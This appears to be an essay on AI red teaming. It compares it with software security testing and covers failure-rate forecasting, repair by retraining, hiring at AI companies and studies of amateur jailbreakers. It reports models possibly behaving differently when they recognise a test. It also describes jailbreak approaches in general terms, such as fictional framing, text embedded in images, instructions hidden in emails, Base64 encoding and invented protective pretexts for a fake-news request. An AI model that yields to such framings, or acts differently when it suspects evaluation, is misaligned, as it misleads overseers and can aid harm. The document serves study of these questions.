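OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method samples prompts from recent conversations with an older model. Researchers remove the older model's reply from each conversation, have the new model write a replacement, and search the replacements for failures. They use the failure rate in this sample to predict the new model's failure rate after release, and the company can later compare the prediction with the actual rate.

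For GPT-5.4, the forecasts tracked the real rates fairly well. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, among 13 kinds of failure whose frequency changed by more than half from one model to the next, the method got the direction of change right for 12, while a set of deliberately challenging prompts got it right for 7. The sample is small, but 7 of 13 is about what random guessing would achieve. Challenging prompts are good for finding failures, but this set seems to have been poor at predicting how often users would encounter those failures.

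The 3/*n* bound also doesn't protect against an attacker. It limits the average failure rate over requests drawn in the same way as the tester's sample, and an attacker chooses requests differently. Suppose one peculiar phrasing makes the model fail every time, but ordinary users would type it once in ten billion requests. It adds almost nothing to the average, and a tester wouldn't find it with any realistic number of random tries. Someone who searches for it, keeping whatever gets a partial answer and changing the rest, may find it in an afternoon and can then use it to make the model fail every time.

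An attacker can also succeed through persistence alone. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 tries and 95% in 3,000. Testers can honestly report a bound like 0.1% on the failure rate in ordinary use, but for resistance to attack they have to say how hard they searched and by what means.

A more mundane obstacle to reproducing a finding is that the model may have changed since. According to the release notes, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on its answers at two settings in January 2026, and accidentally reduced a third. It made another reduction on February 3 and restored the third setting the next day. When it retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces an October 2026 note about an update to GPT-6 in ChatGPT for people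 on free and cheaper plans. The main GPT-6 on two more expensive plans did not change, so two testers who entered the same prompt into "GPT-6" on the same day could be testing different versions.

A penetration tester can usually identify a program by its version number. For a hosted model, a usable report needs the exact model version, if the developer reveals it, along with the date, the settings, any instructions added around the conversation, the number of tries, and how many of them produced the failure.

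### Explaining why it happened

When the auditor of the expenses program finds that nothing compares the manager's team with the claim's team, the auditor can use that explanation to convince the developer, show where the repair belongs, and find other places to look, such as the code for rejecting claims. A tester who cannot explain the burglary reply can do none of this. Bullwinkel and colleagues include the last problem in their second unknown: a red team that doesn't know why one prompt worked has little idea which others would.

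The case studies in their paper show the difference. Each lists the weakness behind the failure. For a video-processing application, the weakness is CWE-918, the number in a public catalogue of software flaws for one that lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. The team had traced it to one outdated component. In another case, a model usually refused illegal requests when they were typed but often complied when the instructions appeared as text on an image. The weakness listed there is "Insufficient VLM safety training" (a VLM is a model that takes both pictures and text). That entry is correct, but it means little more than that the model complied because nobody had trained it well enough to refuse.

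OpenAI lists more specific reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision of the Spec. It may accidentally produce the wrong behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. Any of the last three could explain the burglary scene. Perhaps the training examples of refusals included no plays, or thousands of examples of harmless fiction made the model more willing to continue any story. These two causes would need different remedies, but the transcript would look the same in either case.

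Testers can vary one thing at a time, as a programmer would when hunting an ordinary bug. They might keep the wording and drop the stage directions, or keep the play and replace the burglary with a forged cheque. If the model fails 14 times in 200 with the play and never in 200 without it, the fictional setting clearly matters for this request. This evidence is useful to a developer because it shows the conditions under which the failure occurs, but researchers have to look inside the network to find the mechanism.

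Guessing a model's flaws from how it was trained is also risky. Microsoft ran the later stages of training for its Phi-3.5 models, where refusals come from, only in English. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well. An auditor used to looking for missing checks would have expected the refusals to be missing in those languages. The researchers caution that the result may not hold for languages with less text available.

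### Rating the severity

Security testers rate a flaw by what an attacker could gain, how much access the attack needs and who would suffer. They often disagree about the rating, as they might over the error messages in OpenMRS, but the dispute is usually about facts that someone can look up.

The tester first has to decide what the model gave away in the burglary reply. "Try the back windows" is advice anyone could think of. Instructions for a particular lock might matter more, or they might be in every hobbyist's handbook, and the tester would need a locksmith to tell which. People will also disagree about how much the model should tell a playwright. This is the third of Microsoft's unknowns. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that judging such harms requires a detailed policy covering a wide range of scenarios, which is roughly what people writing behaviour specifications are trying to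 produce.

How serious a failure is also depends on who triggers it. Security testers mostly ask what a determined attacker could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish that attacker from a user who draws out harmful content by accident, and judge that the accident is probably worse even when the content is identical. If a chatbot turns abusive while helping a child with homework, it upsets someone who wasn't seeking abuse, unlike a user who spent an hour coaxing it to respond that way. A tester trained to imitate attackers could miss accidental failures because no attacker is needed to cause them.

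Authority levels in the Model Spec offer a rough scale of severity, since breaking a hard rule is presumably worse than breaking a default about tone. But a revision to the spec can change how severe a flaw appears. Mowshowitz points out that the October 2026 revision moved a principle about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the highest level, which nobody can override, to one that users can override. A report on an unwanted deletion of files could therefore call it a breach of a hard rule in September but only a breach of a default in November, even though the damage is the same.

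### Repair, and why retraining is not a patch

The expenses program needs one more condition in the code that approves claims. A programmer adds it, the tester repeats the request, and the server rejects it. Since the change touches a few lines, the programmer can also say fairly confidently what it doesn't affect.

To repair the chatbot, the developer might add burglary scenes with good refusals to the training data and train the model further. This changes the same weights that hold everything else the model can do. Afterwards the model will probably refuse the original scene, but nobody knows in advance whether the training will generalise far enough for it to refuse the same request as a radio play, a song or a bedtime story. The training may also generalise too far, leaving a model that won't help with crime fiction.

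The retest therefore needs more than the original prompt. If the model failed 14 times in 200 before the repair and never in 200 after it, the repair has worked for that prompt, and the failure rate is now somewhere below 1.5%. For the neighbouring prompts, it makes sense to withhold some variants from the developer, since a model may do well on examples it was trained on and still fail on others. The tester should also try some innocent requests about plays and locks, to see whether the model has started refusing them.

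A change made for one purpose can affect other behavior. In June 2025, OpenAI released an update to its o4-mini model meant to improve the length of its responses. The company withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected more responses being flagged for their content. Flags aren't proof of harm, but a tester who checked only length would have approved the update.

Developers respond with repeated rounds of red teaming and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix cycles", until a model withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used these cycles on its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect them to end in a guarantee, citing theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing some output, a long enough prompt will draw it out. On that view, training makes jailbreaks harder to find but doesn't eliminate them.

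Sinha and colleagues also stress that many AI flaws have no known fix, and give an example from image classifiers. Researchers have known for over a decade that small alterations to a picture can fool these programs, but have made little progress in preventing it. Software security already has a few such problems. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general cure, and the protocol that routes traffic between internet networks is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. The industry patches particular attacks where it can, makes the rest harder to carry out, and puts several layers of defence around the weak part. Security testers who have worked on such problems have some relevant practice, although most of their reports will have ended with a patch.

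Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest recording classes of AI vulnerability separately from instances, as the security profession does with software flaws. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues kinds of flaw, such as CWE-918, the kind found in Microsoft's video application. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records individual flaws in particular products. An unpatchable AI vulnerability would be a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific way of exploiting it would be a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry. For example, "Fictional settings weaken refusals" would be a class, and the burglary scene, with a named model, a date and 14 failures in 200, would be an instance. The developer could then close the instance after retraining but leave the class open, so that readers of the record wouldn't mistake one successful repair for a solution to the whole problem.

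It is hard to tell where one flaw in a model ends and another begins. In ordinary software, two flaws are separate if they are in separate pieces of code. But if an attack framed as a stage play stops working after a repair, and the same attack framed as a radio play still works, the second could be a new vulnerability or a sign that the repair was incomplete. Without a known cause, the answer is a matter of convention, and a company that counts every rewording separately will report far more vulnerabilities and repairs than one that doesn't.

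Some models can't be repaired after release. Sinha and colleagues note that once a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep running the flawed copy whatever the developer does next. They recommend longer disclosure timetables for such flaws and coordination among more of the people affected. They also want designers to build systems that stay safe when the model inside them fails.

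Bullwinkel and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this kind of layered defence. They compare prompt injections with buffer overflows, a common flaw of the early 2000s in which a program writes data past the end of the space reserved for it. Programmers never eliminated them, but better defences made them much less of a problem. One reason for doubt is that programmers understood exactly why buffer overflows happened.

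### When the model recognises the test

All the arithmetic above assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but a model may be able to distinguish the two. When models write out their reasoning before answering, the text sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test.

Ordinary software rarely behaves differently when it is being tested, but it has happened. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Engineers had written that check on purpose, and investigators could find it in the code. A language model can recognize a test without anyone programming it to, because the text it learns from contains many descriptions of AI tests. It can also recognize a contrived situation from much the same signs a person would.

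A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, but the suspicion alone weakens a result with no failures. If the model never fails in 3,000 tries but suspects a test in nearly all of them, the tester has an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate when it suspects a test, and hardly any evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation might behave unusually well, or it might behave worse because it assumes nothing there is real. In the second case, a tester would report a failure that users would never see. The October Model Spec addresses the second case. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if there are signs of a simulation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects, when direct effects matter just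 as much. The rule is also awkward to check, because a tester has to compare the model's behavior in an obvious simulation with its behavior in a convincing situation.

More realistic tests should be harder for models to detect. Deployment Simulation has an advantage because its prompts come from real conversations and so contain fewer of the oddities that reveal a test. The researchers measured both the failures and how often models detected the evaluation. Testers can do the same whenever a model writes out its reasoning, and report the failure rate separately for the tries in which it mentioned a test.

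Security red teams already know how to keep an exercise secret from the client's staff. With a language model, the tester has to keep the model itself from detecting the test, and the model processes every word the tester sends.

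## What skills do company red teams say they need?

Judging the burglary reply requires a locksmith's knowledge as well as a tester's. Companies that test their own AI models need this kind of subject expertise in many fields, and several have described whom they hire or invite to help. Most combine security testers with people from other backgrounds. The skills they ask for depend largely on whether the person will test a model, test the software around it, or assess the danger of the information the model can provide.

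### Microsoft's lessons for security staff

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018. At first the team mostly looked for ordinary security vulnerabilities and for ways to fool older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. It now also tests for harms such as bias and hateful content, which the company groups under "responsible AI". By October 2024 it had tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations.

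Most of those products were more than a bare model. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the mix as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins (add-ons that connect a model to other services) and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). A web security tester would have found parts of about three-quarters of the products familiar. The percentages don't show how much time each type took, and one large model may have taken more effort than several small apps.

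Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each of the team's findings in five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. A security tester would recognise the scheme, but Microsoft uses some of its terms more broadly. The actor may mean no harm, and the impact may be an upsetting conversation instead of a stolen file. Here is how it might apply to the email assistant and to a chatbot that a bereaved person turns to:

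| Part | Email assistant | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that can read a mailbox and send messages | A model with no tools |
| Actor | A stranger who emails the user | The user, who wants comfort |
| Techniques | Hidden instructions in the email | None; the user talks about the death |
| Weakness | The model can't reliably tell the email's text from its user's request | Training that prepared the model poorly for grief |
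| Impact | A confidential file reaches the stranger | The user feels worse or follows bad advice |

Microsoft did test how chatbots respond to users in distress, although such cases involve no attacker to imitate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start with the impact an attack could have, then choose techniques that could produce it. Outsiders testing ordinary software often start with techniques that have worked elsewhere and see what happens. Starting from the harm partly makes up for the missing design specification, because testers with no rule to break can still decide beforehand which outcomes would be bad and for whom.

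They also tell testers to find out what a system can do and where people will use it. An attack that hides a request in code works only if the model can decode it, so it may fail on a weak model and work on a strong one. The stakes also depend on the use, since the same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records. An auditor also starts by finding out what a program is for, but nobody can give the tester of a model a complete list of its abilities, some of which appear only in testing.

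Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend preferring simple attacks, such as rewording a request or editing a picture by hand, because these often work and real attackers use them. Much academic work on attacking AI instead depends on gradients. A researcher with a model's weights can calculate a gradient to find which tiny changes to an input would push the output furthest in a chosen direction. The advice to prefer simple attacks suits penetration testers, who are used to taking the easiest way in, better than it suits people trained to value clever algorithms.

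A red team can have a language model check thousands of replies for hate speech or explicit sexual content. In January 2025, Microsoft wrote that models were less reliable at judging replies about medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, and that specialists should assess those. Models have improved a great deal since then, so fewer subjects may need a specialist now.

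Microsoft also wants people who know other cultures, because a translated test may miss what is harmful in another culture. For example, a joke about the king that would be harmless in Sweden can lead to prison in Thailand. Microsoft also asks for emotional intelligence, to tell whether a reply would help a distressed person or only sounds correct.

Microsoft wrote these lessons for security professionals, so they can be read as a list of what its red team thinks people who already know how to attack a system still have to learn.

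### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI has published most about the testers it brings in from outside. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, date the practice to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator. They give four purposes, with an example of most:

- **Finding new risks.** Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice.
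- **Testing protections.** Testers got past DALL-E's defences against sexual images by asking for things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.
- **Adding knowledge of a field.** Scientists examined how well the o1 models could write procedures for biology experiments, and where they fell short.
- **Independence.** Outsiders have less of a conflict of interest, real or apparent, than the company's own staff.

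Testing protections is the red-teaming purpose most similar to a penetration test. The voice imitation was unintentional, so the testers mostly had to notice it and realise that it mattered. OpenAI's own employees can't provide independence, however skilled they are.

OpenAI's own staff usually make the first choice of what to test, because they have seen the early results and know how the company built the model. For each area, they ask "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" and use the answers to decide whom to invite. For GPT-4, they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that a model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, misinformation and biased images mattered more, and so did different kinds of experience. The right mix of people may also vary by education, gender, age, location and language. Once the outside testers start work, they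 can narrow the areas or add to them.

Cybersecurity is one of at least a dozen areas on OpenAI's list, which also includes medicine, law and elections. The questions under that heading are about how much a model would help an attacker, for instance by finding bugs or writing a deceptive email to a chosen victim, not whether somebody could break into the model. A security expert may therefore join a red team for much the same reason as a doctor, to judge whether the model's answers are correct and dangerous. Someone else may be better at getting the model to give those answers. People who say AI red teams need security expertise often don't make clear whether they mean judging the answers or getting the model to give them.

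OpenAI also has to decide which version of a model the testers get. An early version without safety training shows what the model can do when nothing restrains it. But it can be harder to use, it may not show the model's full abilities, and the findings may be out of date by launch. Later versions let testers try to get around the refusals and filters. Only the released product has every protection, including the systems that detect and respond to misuse, but by then the public is using it too.

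The skills testers need depend partly on how OpenAI gives them access to the model. Some use the same chat page as customers, which requires no technical knowledge. Others send requests from their own programs, which lets them run many tests but requires them to know how to code. OpenAI has also used a page that shows several replies side by side. The instructions for testers may describe the model's abilities, its safeguards and the risks that most interest the company. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often keeps the instructions open-ended so that testers can explore.

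Testers then record the prompts and replies, the kind of problem, how serious they think it is and how they decided. This is a sensible start on a bug report, but Ahmad and colleagues' list of common elements, which they don't present as complete, doesn't include how many tries it took to produce the failure.

Someone at OpenAI then has to check whether each finding breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, the company must decide whether to write one or change how it wants the model to behave. An AI red teamer's report may therefore lead to a new rule, whereas an auditor's finding, such as a sales manager being able to approve an engineer's taxi fare, can normally be checked against an existing one.

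Some findings become automated tests. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then built tests to study this ability further. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones testers had written. A few people with unusual knowledge can therefore contribute to tests that run long after they leave.

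Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of this kind of testing. It takes a lot of time and money, and a later update to the model can make its findings obsolete. Reading harmful material can distress testers. A newly discovered jailbreak is dangerous if it leaks, and outsiders who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, people also need more knowledge to judge their answers, which is the limitation most relevant to skill. A chemistry student could spot the mistakes in a weak model's procedure, but perhaps only a working chemist could say whether a strong model's procedure was right.

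Anthropic has given some outside testers more access and information. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's work with two government bodies that test AI, one American and one British. Anthropic gave them models with different levels of protection, from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. It also told them how the safeguards fit together, what vulnerabilities were known, and exactly what the content rules were. The testers could also see scores from classifiers, which are separate programs that rate text for harm.

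Anthropic reports that the documents helped testers focus on valuable targets instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". People had designed the safeguards, as they had the expenses program, so documents could explain the design.

### What employers look for

Google's AI red team developed alongside an older security red team. In 2023, Google described the AI team as closely aligned with traditional red teams but with the AI expertise that complex attacks require. The four speakers in *AI red teaming tradecraft*, by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, had a mix of security and AI backgrounds. One had been a penetration tester, one had helped lead AI red teams for the US Department of Defense, one came from AI ethics and one had researched attacks on machine-learning systems.

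More recently, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, call a strong attacker mindset the most critical asset, and add that most red teams already have it. Understanding how an AI system works helps, but many attacks don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacking AI to social engineering, which in security means manipulating people into giving away access or secrets. Security red teams have long done this to employees, so the skill could transfer, although a specialist in reading source code may never have practised it.

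Google's two teams also work together. For example, the security team might break into an internal system so that the AI team can reach the place where engineers build or train a model. Sinha and colleagues use a review of AI red-teaming papers, and no team in those papers reported this kind of ordinary break-in. Google also has written rules of engagement and requires a detailed log of every exercise, which are security practices that Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt.

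NVIDIA's red team is made up of offensive security professionals (people who attack systems to test them) and data scientists. It assesses machine-learning systems from an information security perspective. This is a narrower remit than Microsoft's, which may explain the shorter list of professions.

Job advertisements are more specific about what each company considers essential. For its *Staff Red Team Specialist, Safeguards* role, Anthropic requires experience in penetration testing, red teaming or application security, and skill with standard tools for attacking websites. Experience with AI security is only an advantage. Conventional security skills matter more because the specialist will test Anthropic's products for problems such as payment fraud and account manipulation, as well as new kinds of abuse involving AI agents.

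Microsoft's job posting *Security Researcher II* (2025) is aimed at red teamers looking "to break into the AI field". It requires either two years of penetration testing or two years of AI research or product development.

OpenAI's requirements change with the task. Its *Red Team Specialist* opening is for a cybersecurity role. Candidates may specialize in security or in evaluating AI models, but they must know enough of the other field to work across both. They must also be able to write code and to distinguish a model that only broke a rule from one that would give a real attacker something useful. The *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* opening requires at least eight years of technical CBRN experience and lists previous experience testing AI models under "nice to have".

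| Company | Role or team | Main background | Experience with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Red team specialist for products | Penetration testing, red teaming or application security | An advantage |
| Microsoft | AI red team researcher | Any of several fields, including penetration testing | One way to qualify |
| OpenAI | Cyber red team specialist | Cybersecurity or model evaluation | Working knowledge at least |
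| OpenAI | Biosafety red team specialist | CBRN work, eight years or more | An advantage |
| Google | AI red team | Security and AI, with an attacker's mindset | Specialists on the team |
| NVIDIA | AI red team | Offensive security and data science | Specialists on the team |

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, have probably made security skills more valuable to these teams. Fabian and Rosenblatt point out that hidden instructions are far riskier when a model can handle sensitive data and take important actions. They add that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company builds a model into a product. Several posts from late 2025 listed on NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page cover agents, including assistants that write and run code.

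Red teamers increasingly have to build agents as well as attack them. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026) urges red teams to develop agents that imitate those of real attackers, automating one part of an exercise at a time. The article is mostly about attacks on company networks, but it also touches on design knowledge. An intruder's agent can read a company's technical documentation very quickly, so defenders can no longer rely much on a complicated system being hard to learn.

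These accounts record what companies believe they need, but none compares a mixed team with another kind. A fair test would give the same model, for the same number of hours, to a group of penetration testers, a group of machine-learning researchers and a mixed group, then count the distinct, serious failures each found. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the biologists and ethicists found problems that security staff would have missed. Microsoft's testers may succeed with simple attacks partly because they try those most often.

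The companies also decide what to publish. OpenAI's examples all come from campaigns that found something. In a paper about the benefits of outside testers, it would have had little reason to mention a campaign in which they found nothing its own staff had missed. Job advertisements are less open to this problem, since a company that asks for the wrong skills suffers the consequences, but they describe the skills a company hopes to find, and the person it hires may not have them all.

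### How a person's training shapes the search

Testers from different fields may not agree on what they are looking for. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to make models misbehave.

Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search through endless possible prompts for ones that work. They cared about how often their attacks succeeded, how varied the attacks were and how much of the range of prompts they covered. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or statements that contradict each other. They began by defining the problem and measured results against labelled examples. With the burglary scene, someone in the first group might try a hundred other fictional settings, while someone in the second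 might first decide which replies count as burglary advice.

The two groups also used different methods. Of the twenty participants who saw the task as a search, nineteen tested only single prompts and one studied longer conversations. Both participants who saw it as detection studied longer conversations. With only two people in that group, the difference could easily be a coincidence. Some failures appear only over several turns, because a user can conceal the purpose of a request by approaching it gradually.

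Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the search view to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and the detection view to natural language processing, the older field of getting computers to handle text. Their own figures fit this only loosely. Fourteen participants described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, so at least twelve people with that background took the search view. Training may well matter, but this division of the disciplines doesn't predict which view someone takes.

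Individual comments are better evidence. One participant with a machine-learning background had come to see the field as mostly rewriting prompts, and felt that "this kind of work does not contribute much in terms of technology". Microsoft's red team recommends such simple methods because they work. A researcher who needs to publish something technically new has a reason to neglect them, even if an attacker would use them.

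People's lives outside work also affected their judgement. One participant was unsure whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the place where he did his research. One team, building a dataset about social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Another participant concentrated on illegal activities because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. None of these choices is obviously wrong, but a company that used the datasets would adopt them too, perhaps without knowing.

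Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) acknowledges a similar bias, since most of the company's red teaming was in English and from a US perspective. One remedy was a project with Singapore's government in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay, on topics relevant to users there. Anthropic also consulted specialist organisations on subjects such as child safety and election integrity. By contrast, none of the 22 interviewees had red-teamed with experts from outside computer science, although several thought it would help.

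The interviews can't show how security testers compare. Every participant had a background in computer science, fifteen were doctoral students, and only three came from industry. The researchers also left out work on security exploits when looking for people to interview. Seven participants described safety or security as their focus, but a professional who tests company networks by breaking into them might give a third definition of the job.

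### Do the complaints of 2024 still hold?

Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises in 2024 and were especially concerned about who took part. Some teams were hand-picked experts, some were crowds of paid workers or visitors to an event, and some were language models attacking other models. In two cases, testing lasted six or seven months before release. Crowd members typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to look for failures they could produce quickly. A risk that took longer to expose might have gone untested, and the report would have looked the same as if the model had passed.

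Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Nineteen dealt only with risks that nearly everyone would call failures, such as leaking private information, and most of the rest covered both. Security testers are used to failures that few people dispute, so their experience helps them least in judging results on the disputed risks, which were the sole focus of two-thirds of the papers.

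CSET finds that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation," which means testing a model to learn what it can do. OpenAI's cyber specialist does both, measuring how much the models could help attackers and trying to defeat the safeguards meant to prevent that. An expert could be excellent at measuring capabilities but poor at defeating safeguards.

Job advertisements show that companies have become more open about whom they employ, but there is still no agreed standard. Even in 2026, most of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reported no particular criteria for choosing the humans who judge a model's replies. None of the six exercises came with a complete account of its cost, and Ahmad and colleagues call external red teaming resource-intensive without giving a figure. This makes it hard to say whether a company should hire one more biologist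 or three more penetration testers.

Feffer and colleagues also criticized what happened after the exercises. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and it was often unclear whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. OpenAI and Anthropic have since described how they turn findings into repeatable tests and new safeguards, which answers part of the complaint. But outsiders usually see only the examples a company selects, so they can't easily check how many other findings were handled the same way.

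None of the six cases used a large team of ordinary people with plenty of time and freedom to explore. Feffer and colleagues thought such a team might examine a wider range of risks, because its members wouldn't have to rush towards the easiest failures. The team would still need experts to judge what it found.

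## Why can people without security training jailbreak models?

Something like that team of ordinary people formed on its own after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People with all kinds of jobs, some far removed from computer security, spent their free time making chatbots break their own rules and posted the results online. If they did well, either a security background adds little to jailbreaking, or these people had other skills that served the same purpose.

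### The first jailbreakers

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with those most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, mainly on Twitter, Slack and Discord, and asked each one to suggest others. They also asked participants to share their screens and explain what they were doing as they attacked a model. One interviewee later joined the researchers and helped analyse the interviews.

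To protect anonymity, the paper lists participants' job titles without saying who held which. Participants included an artist, a game designer, a startup founder and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. There were also software engineers, research scientists, professors of two ranks and a penetration tester. Some participants worked on professional red teams, so the group was not purely amateur.

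This way of recruiting finds people who are good at jailbreaking and like to talk about it. Someone who tried for an evening and failed would have had nothing to post. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how successful jailbreakers work, but they can't show how often untrained people succeed.

Inie and colleagues found five traits in what participants did. The first was looking for limits. One participant explained that red teaming differs from ordinary prompting because you try to get something from the model that you want and its creators don't. Participants also meant no harm, wrote their attacks by hand, built on each other's work, and had what the researchers call an "alchemist mindset", meaning that they proceeded by trial and error without a theory of why anything worked.

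Some of these traits partly reflect how the study was set up. The researchers recruited from communities that shared jailbreaks openly, so they were likely to find people who collaborated and unlikely to find criminals, who would probably not have identified themselves anyway. They also chose to study attacks written by hand. The alchemist mindset is the most informative of the five traits because nothing in the recruitment favoured it.

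### How they explained the model to themselves

Participants had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, but participants also used at least 18 other terms, including "spellcasting" and "fairness evaluation". They pictured the model in different ways too, most commonly as a fortress with walls to get around. Others described it as an object they could push into a corner, a vehicle to steer, or a material to bend.

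A person who pictures a model as a fortress will look for a gap in the wall, while someone who pictures it as an object may try steady pressure over several messages. Either picture can lead to a working attack, even if it is wrong. Security testers probably find the fortress the most natural picture, but it is misleading in one respect, because the same weights hold a model's refusals and its knowledge, with no wall between them.

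Some participants gave up on explanations. One liked to call prompts spells and models demons, as a joking reminder of how little anyone understood. The same participant rejected the idea of a toolbox, because people know what a tool is for, and preferred to speak of powders and potions with unknown contents. Another said the work felt like hacking "at something with a machete".

Their trial and error was still far from random. One participant imagined writing directions for a diligent person with a high school education who couldn't ask questions. This participant looked for problems in the model's reply and rewrote the directions to deal with each one. The same person also claimed to have enough intuition to judge quickly which technique would work. That intuition is a kind of knowledge about models, even if it is hard to write down.

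The hackers and testers whom Votipka and colleagues interviewed also learned by trying things, but they were trying to understand a particular program, and they corrected their understanding when something surprised them. When a tester discovers that the expenses server accepts claim numbers missing from the approval page, that stays true until someone changes the code, and the same mistake will turn up in other companies' programs for years. A jailbreaker's discoveries went out of date much faster. Inie and colleagues' participants saw developers block attacks from week to week during the study. Specific techniques stopped working sooner than general strategies, so the lasting part of the skill was a sense of what kind of thing to try next.

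Most participants also kept poor records. They had scattered notes and screenshots, and many thought they should be more organised. Screenshots are enough for social media but not for a bug report. Security testers have to write reports that a sceptical client can check, so their training should make them better at record-keeping than the hobbyists.

### What they learned from each other

One participant estimated that the active group on Twitter had at most a dozen people, who kept adapting one another's ideas like improv comedians. A few participants collected examples in blog posts, with notes on what each seemed to show. These posts roughly substituted for the published lists of common flaws that security testers use.

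Professionals learned from the hobbyists too. A member of a company red team said that the team had begun with an academic method for attacking older AI systems that output a number. When the team moved on to systems that produced text, it went back to "square one" and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing in the last six months". This is one person's account, but it is a fairly direct report that even expertise in attacking AI failed to transfer.

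Chatbots were new to everyone in late 2022, so security professionals had little head start. An amateur who spent that December playing with ChatGPT may have had as much relevant practice as anyone outside the companies that built such models. That parity can't have lasted, because companies have since hired full-time staff for this work.

### An experiment with 92 participants

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who answered 5 or lower counted as novices, and the other 46 as experts. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples, so that participants would come up with their own ideas.

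Every participant had to get GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, but they couldn't consult each other. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write the prompts. The researchers scored the replies by hand, giving refusals zero and more detailed answers higher scores.

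People in both groups often succeeded. The experts were more likely to get detailed answers and to find several different ways of getting them, while some of the novices failed on every try. The two groups also went about the task differently:

| | Self-rated novices (46) | Self-rated experts (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Began by simply asking for the story | 39 | 11 |
| Success from simply asking | None | None |
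| Main source of ideas | Their own invention | Known jailbreaks, which 41 imitated |
| Variety of ideas | Wider | Narrower |
| Best reply | Sometimes only refusals | More often a detailed story |

After the plain request failed, 21 of the novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but these failed too. Some novices then invented excuses for the request, including a kind the researchers hadn't seen before, in which they claimed the story would protect someone. Every participant who tried this got at least one detailed reply.

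The experts' knowledge helped them skip some useless first steps and gave them templates, but it may also have narrowed their search. Yu and colleagues suggest that the novices' ideas were more varied because fewer examples had influenced them. Auditors have a similar problem when they absorb the developers' assumptions and stop testing them.

Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to people's best scores. With 46 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. We can also infer little from it about help from today's much stronger models. Yu and colleagues do not report a similar test for the gap between novices and experts, so the size of that gap is uncertain too.

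The experiment also covered a narrow range of people and tasks. Almost two-thirds of the participants were between 18 and 25, and few rated their knowledge at 8 or above, so the "experts" were mostly people who thought they knew a fair amount. They attacked one model with one request, for a fake news story, which nearly anyone can recognize.

### Five possible explanations

The most obvious explanation is that attackers can use ordinary language. Inie and colleagues call this the first time in history that people could hack a computer without any particular knowledge of computing.

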